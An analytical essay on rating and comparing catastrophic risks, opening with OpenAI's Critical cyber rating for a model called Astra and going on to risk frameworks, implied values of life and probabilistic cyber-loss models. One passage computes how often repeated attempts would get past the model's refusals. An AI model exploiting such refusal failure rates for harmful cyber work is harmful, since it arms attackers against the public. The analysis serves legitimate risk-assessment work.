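On 7 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cyber security. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) compared this to the company's approach in 2025, when its models began to show advanced abilities in biology. OpenAI has acknowledged that it sometimes treats a model as past a threshold because it can't show that the model is below it. A "High" rating given as a precaution in one domain would therefore rest on quite different evidence from a "High" rating based on demonstrated capability in another.

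Direct evidence supported Astra's final rating. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, reports that the model scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. On this test, Astra did much better than its predecessor and also found and used two zero-days. In expert-led tests, it built an attack that took over a computer when the browser opened a single file. It also combined several flaws in a well-defended operating system to go from an ordinary account to root.

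This is strong evidence that Astra can attack hardened software. It is weaker evidence that Astra can attack "many" critical systems, as the threshold requires, because the published examples concern browsers and an operating system, and a power station's control software may be a different challenge. The range of systems matters because OpenAI explained the rating using the first Critical condition, which concerns zero-days. Later results give the rating some support. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported in November that a specialised successor had helped develop working attacks for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown.

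OpenAI rated Astra Critical and released it two days later, having decided that its safeguards reduced the risk enough. OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks and held back larger runs for longer, but continued smaller-scale work. The 2025 framework has no finished standard for Critical safeguards, and OpenAI wrote there that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Outsiders can therefore compare Astra's safeguards with OpenAI's later descriptions of them, but not with a standard published in advance.

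The rating describes Astra's abilities before safeguards, so it goes in the numerator of Kaplan and Garrick's formula. A Critical model with good safeguards may be less risky than a High one that anybody can download. OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases an equally capable model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, stays more protective than the competitor and doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk. Models with the same rating could therefore have different safeguards in different years.

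The same safeguards would also leave different amounts of danger in cyber security and biology. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a test where attackers tried to trick it into harmful cyber work, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success and there were no other safeguards, someone who tried 20 times would have about an 83 per cent chance (1 − 0.915²⁰) of succeeding at least once. OpenAI also uses classifiers, monitoring and restricted access. A criminal who still gets one working attack out of a model may hit some targets before defenders notice and fix the flaw, but one working recipe for a contagious new pathogen could be enough for a pandemic. A failure rate that is tolerable in cyber security could therefore be far too high in biology.

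Cyber and biology models also differ in their defensive uses. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has begun releasing fixes for 81 serious flaws that OpenAI's researchers found with GPT-6 Cyber. Each fix makes the browser permanently harder to attack through that flaw. A biology model that designed a dangerous new virus might help scientists start on a vaccine, but they would still have to test it, manufacture it and persuade people to take it.

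OpenAI could make the levels comparable by borrowing from CVSS 4.0 and asking experts in both fields to compare concrete cases, such as a novice with a High biology model and a ransomware gang with a Critical cyber model. The experts would estimate how likely each attack was and how many people it might kill. Their estimates might be very uncertain, but they would be in the same units for both fields.

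## How the frameworks choose, weight and test their attributes

Security engineers, health agencies, governments and AI companies compare dangers by listing their attributes. They differ on who assigns the values, how to combine them and whether anyone checks the result.

| Framework | Attributes | Who assigns the values | Scale | How they are combined | Test against outcomes or second raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
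| Manheim's comparison | 3 | Manheim | Words | Not combined | None known |
| Attack surface metric | 3 | Researchers, from source code | Points meant as ratios | Three separate sums | Some steps checked, totals untested |
| CVSS 3.1 base score | 8 | Security analysts | Ordinal answers with fixed numbers | Formula | Both; 68% of repeat raters changed a severity rating |
| EPSS | Over 1,000 | A statistical model | Measured data | Weights learned from past attacks | Attacks in the next 30 days |
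| CDC's influenza tool | 10 | Experts | 1 to 10 | Weighted sum | None known |
| SpillOver | 31 | Researchers | 0 to 5 | Weighted sum | Known human viruses, partly circular |
| Lundberg and Willis | 17 | Researchers, with expert review | Numbers and words | Participants' judgement | Agreement among three groups |
| UK risk register | Likelihood and 7 impacts | Government departments | Ordinal bands | Matrix | None known |
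| Chin's codes | 7 | Chin | Named categories | Not combined | None known |
| Saeri and colleagues | Likelihood and severity | 272 experts | Percentages over five levels | Average | None yet; the forecasts run to 2030 |
| EU code | 6 | Each company | Words | Company's judgement | None known |
| OpenAI's criteria | 5 | OpenAI | Yes or no | All five must hold | None known |

Catastrophes are too rare for monthly checks like those EPSS gets, but comparing two raters' scores doesn't require a catastrophe. Two British departments could independently score the same flood scenario, and two AI companies could apply the EU's six attributes to the same risk.

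The ways of combining attributes also differ in how they treat a single low value. In a weighted sum, a high value on another attribute can offset it. Under OpenAI's rule, failing any one criterion excludes a risk, as the measurability criterion did for nuclear weapons. Critics can dispute the weights in a sum because they are visible. OpenAI's rule has no weights, but whoever writes the list still decides how many criteria a risk must meet.

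### Physical measures and public ratings

Most of these lists began with somebody's judgement about what matters. In *The nature of technological hazard*, Hohenemser, Kates and Slovic (1983) looked at how many separate properties such a list really contains. They scored 93 technological hazards on 12 measures, including how long the harmful thing persists, how long its effects take to appear, and how many people a single event could kill. They called the resulting profile "hazardousness".

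Factor analysis then reduced the 12 measures to five composite dimensions that captured most of their variation. The method groups measures that are correlated across all the hazards. If hazards that score high on one measure usually score high on two others, one composite can replace all three. One of the five composites combined persistence, delay and effects on later generations.

Slovic also worked on attributes from public opinion. In a 1978 study, he and his colleagues asked people to rate 30 activities and technologies on nine characteristics, such as whether people face the risk voluntarily and how well they understand it. Fox-Glassman and Weber returned to those characteristics nearly forty years later in *What makes risk acceptable?* (2016). They contrast this approach with mathematical models of risk that focus on outcomes and their probabilities.

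Many of the nine characteristics were correlated. For example, people tended to see voluntary risks as familiar and controllable. Two composites accounted for about 75 per cent of the variation, according to *Risk Perception in Poland*. One, usually called "dread", covers fear, severe consequences and the potential for catastrophe. The other, "unknown risk", covers unfamiliarity.

Analysts who draw their attributes from public ratings learn which properties of a risk make people want protection, which is useful to a government accountable to them. But the ratings measure perception, and a new technology can seem unfamiliar and frightening whether or not it is likely to kill anyone. Physical measures avoid this problem, although someone still has to choose the 12 to use.

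### What factor analysis can and can't find

Factor analysis is good at finding overlap between attributes, which can give one property more influence on the total than its weight suggests. Suppose an analyst adds four equally weighted attributes, but three of them are the same property, F, under different names. If the fourth attribute, G, is independent of F and each has a variance (a measure of spread) of 1, the total, 3F + G, has a variance of 3² + 1² = 10. F contributes 9 of that 10, so it accounts for 90 per cent of the variation in the totals despite having three-quarters of the weight.

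Hand-chosen lists could easily include attributes that overlap. The EU code, for example, lists speed and cascading separately, but a harm that spreads through connected systems is often fast for that reason. An analyst who found a strong correlation between the two could merge them or reduce their weights.

However, factor analysis can't show whether an attribute matters, because it uses only differences between the hazards on the list. If every hazard could kill a million people, the attribute for deaths would not vary and would drop out of the results, even though it may be the main reason for comparing those hazards.

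How much of the variation a composite explains also depends on which hazards and characteristics the researchers include. In the 1978 study, unknown risk explained more than dread. *Risk Perception in Poland* reports that when Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein later used 90 hazards and 18 characteristics, the order was reversed and a third composite appeared, for the number of people exposed. The longer lists are enough to explain the change, though people may also have come to care more about dread in the meantime. When a researcher adds several questions about catastrophe, dread explains more of the variation in the answers.

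Correlations found among one set of hazards may also fail to hold in another. A chemical that stays in the soil for decades often harms people long after its release, so persistence and delay are correlated. A stolen AI model also persists, since the thief can keep copying the file, but somebody could do damage with it the same day. A composite that merged persistence with delay would therefore misrepresent the stolen model, even though it suits the chemical.

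Reducing attributes to composites is useless when the only hazards are pathogens, cyber attacks and AI. Three points always lie on a plane, so two composites will reproduce the three profiles perfectly, however many attributes the analyst started with. Even with the ten hazards that Lundberg and Willis profiled, the method could yield at most nine composites from their seventeen attributes.

### What a death is worth in dollars

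A framework can imply weights without stating them. If a threshold can be met by either a set number of deaths or a set financial loss, dividing the loss by the deaths gives the amount of money that counts as equal to one death under that threshold.

| Threshold | Deaths | Money | Money per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues, catastrophic | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |
| UK register, bottom of impact level 4 | 201 | £1 billion | About £5 million |
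| California's law, catastrophic risk | 50 | $1 billion | $20 million |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, severe harm | 1,000 | $100 billion | $100 million |

OpenAI's definition specifies only "thousands" of people and "hundreds of billions" of dollars, so the last row uses the smallest round numbers. With 9,000 people and $100 billion, the rate would be about $11 million, and with 1,000 people and $900 billion, it would be $900 million. OpenAI counts grave injuries as well as deaths, so the rate is per person killed or gravely injured.

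None of these organisations claims to have put a monetary value on a life this way. Saeri and colleagues warn that their thresholds for different harms may not be equivalent. They suggest that an authoritarian regime nobody could remove might belong at the same level of severity as more than 100 million deaths, instead of 1 million.

Their implied dollar value per casualty also changes with severity. "Substantial" harm starts at one casualty or $1 million, and "severe" harm at about 100 casualties or $100 million, so both imply $1 million per casualty. At the catastrophic level, the value drops to $100,000. In the British register, the value per casualty rises with severity instead.

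A threshold that either deaths or damage can meet doesn't have to imply that the two are equally bad. California's law, for example, uses its threshold only to decide what developers must plan for. This reasoning works less well for the 1-to-5 severity scale that Saeri and colleagues used, because they averaged the scores, which treats events with the same score as equally severe. Hurricane Katrina killed fewer than 2,000 people but did more than $100 billion in damage, so it would get a 5 on that scale, the same as an event that killed a million people.

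In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) defined six levels of harm by number of deaths and deliberately set an exchange rate between deaths and other kinds of damage. At four of the levels, one death corresponds to $10 million in damage.

The fourth level is an exception, at 40,000 deaths or $40 billion, but the dollar figure appears to be missing a zero. The table also equates $10 million with 300 people out of work for a year or more, so the fourth level's 12 million unemployed would correspond to $400 billion.

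The other exception is the top level, which starts at 500 million deaths or $400 trillion, equivalent to $800,000 per death. Keeping to $10 million per death would have required a threshold of $5,000 trillion, many times the value of everything people own. No fixed rate can work for the very worst catastrophes, because the equivalent financial loss would exceed total wealth long before the death toll reached its maximum.

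Even a defensible set of weights suits only one question. CDC, for example, uses separate weights for emergence and impact. An analyst who borrows a rate from, say, an insurance study may be using the answer to a different question.

### Why a priority list can waste money

Cox warned that even when every risk has a sound score, addressing risks in order of score can waste money if the projects to reduce them have uncertain, correlated benefits. He considers such correlations common.

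Three hypothetical projects cost the same. A and B each have an even chance of preventing 100 deaths and otherwise prevent none. Both rely on the same untested method of detecting outbreaks, so they succeed or fail together. C has an even chance of preventing 90 deaths and uses a different method.

| Projects bought | Average deaths prevented | Chance of preventing none |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 100 | 50% |
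| A and C | 95 | 25% |

An official with money for two projects might well choose A and C, accepting five fewer expected lives saved to halve the chance of complete failure. With money for only one, the same official would choose A over C. But B is exactly as good as A when considered alone, so any score based on a project's own merits ranks A and B equally, above C. An official who funded projects in order of score would therefore choose A and B.

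Overlapping benefits can make a ranking misleading even without uncertainty. Suppose backup generators would save 90 hospital patients from power cuts of every kind, and protecting the electricity grid from hackers would save 80 people, 70 of them the same patients. A stockpile of antiviral drugs would save 50 others. The generators and the grid project rank highest individually, but together they would save only 100 people, while the generators and the drugs would save 140.

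AI safeguards probably overlap a great deal in the risks they reduce. Saeri and colleagues point out that one model can help with cyber attacks, disinformation and weapons, so a safeguard built into it could reduce several risks at once. An official who scores that safeguard under cyber attacks alone will underestimate its value. The catastrophes may also be correlated, and Saeri and colleagues caution that the separate probabilities don't show how likely at least one catastrophe is.

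The size of a risk is different from the benefit of working on it. If a hazard kills 1,000 people a year and the best available measure prevents 1 per cent of the deaths, the measure saves 10 people a year. A measure that halves the deaths from a hazard that kills 100 people a year saves 50.

The Delphi results contain a mild example. Experts gave weapons and cyberattacks a higher chance of catastrophe than competitive dynamics, but expected practical safeguards to cut the chance slightly more for competitive dynamics, by 10 points instead of 9. The one-point difference is too small to rely on. Saeri and colleagues add that larger cuts may partly reflect higher starting risks, which have more room to fall. Nobody asked what the safeguards would cost, which an official would need to know before spending money on them.

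### Models with probabilities in them

*A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* (Rozell, 2015) recommends replacing qualitative rankings with simple, fully numerical models and having managers review the results. Engineers already do something similar for nuclear power stations, using probabilistic risk assessment. They describe a chain of events that could lead to an accident, estimate the probability of each step and multiply the probabilities.

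Wisakanto and colleagues adapted the method for AI. A simple chain might be:

P(harm) = P(the ability exists) × P(someone misuses it, if it exists) × P(harm follows, if someone misuses it)

Assessors write down the evidence for each step. For example, if testers got past a model's safety filter in 30 per cent of attempts, that figure can support the estimate for one step. A critic can then challenge that estimate without disputing the whole result, which is hard to do when the only output is a score of "high".

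At the end of the procedure, assessors place each scenario in one of nine likelihood bands and one of the six harm levels, and a table converts the pair into a risk level from 0 to 9. This is still a risk matrix, with the faults that Cox found in matrices, although most of its likelihood bands are a known factor of ten apart.

The summary then shows the highest level that any scenario reached. Wisakanto and colleagues chose the maximum so that milder scenarios couldn't dilute a serious one, and for the same reason they keep the highest estimate when assessors still disagree after discussion. The drawback is that finding more scenarios can raise this level but can't lower it, so a developer that examined its system thoroughly could end up with a worse result than one that barely examined it.

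Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, kept the numbers all the way through. They modelled nine kinds of cyber attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states, and estimated the yearly loss from each:

yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

In an invented example, 50 groups that each try 20 times a year, succeed 5 per cent of the time and do $1 million in damage per success would cause $50 million in losses a year. If AI raised each of these four factors by 30 per cent, the loss would be 1.3⁴ = 2.86 times as large, or about $143 million. An analyst who scored the four changes separately might call each one "low".

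Murray and colleagues break the chance of success down further, into the chance of completing each step of an attack. An attack with five steps that each work 55 per cent of the time succeeds in about 5 per cent of attempts. If AI raised the success rate of every step to 65 per cent, the attack would succeed in nearly 12 per cent of attempts.

This approach avoids several of the difficulties with scores. Analysts don't have to choose relative weights for the number of attackers and the chance of success, because the model multiplies the two. They can also model two safeguards together and estimate their combined effect, so overlap need not be a problem. And because the result is in dollars a year, they can compare it with the price of a safeguard.

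### The guesses that remain

Attackers don't publish their staffing or their failures, so Murray and colleagues used historical cases and security companies' reports to estimate losses without AI. They then asked experts how the four factors would change if AI could solve particular problems in two standard tests of hacking skill. This step relied largely on judgement, because no data link success on such a test to the number of real attacks.

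Nine human experts did it for one scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized companies. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five imaginary experts, and one human expert looked for implausible answers.

On the scenario both groups assessed, the AI's probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were up to 70 per cent lower. Such gaps grow when estimates are multiplied. If two factors are each 70 per cent too low, their product is 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 per cent of the correct value, an elevenfold error. The two groups' estimates of how much AI increases the total risk differed by more than a factor of ten in some cases.

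The human experts weren't entirely reliable either. One gave a figure for the risk with AI that was a third of the figure for the risk without it, apparently because they overlooked the starting value.

The best AI of October 2025 increased the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios and reduced it in the other two, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts thought that clumsy AI tools might get in a skilled attacker's way, which is possible. But they also gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than the ones they started from. Cutting off a range's long upper tail lowers the average even when the best guess stays the same, so part of the apparent fall comes from how the AI simulating the experts expressed its uncertainty.

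Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, and they list the models' limitations. The models assume that defenders don't respond to the new attacks and that attackers can use the AI without any safeguards. The experts estimated averages, which may give too little weight to a rare attack with enormous damage. The method also works poorly for a kind of attack that has never happened, because its starting value is zero and multiplying that by any increase still gives zero.

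Those last two gaps are serious for the study of catastrophes, which are rare and often new. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) notes that attackers also adapt, so models built on past data soon go out of date. An analyst can rerun a model with new numbers, but only after noticing that the attackers have changed.

An analyst could build a similar model for biological attacks, but would have even fewer past cases to work from. That model would probably measure harm in deaths, while the cyber models measure it in dollars, so comparing them would require an exchange rate between deaths and dollars. A cyber loss of $50 million a year equals 500 deaths at the rate implied by the Delphi study's catastrophic threshold, but half a death at the rate implied by OpenAI's threshold.
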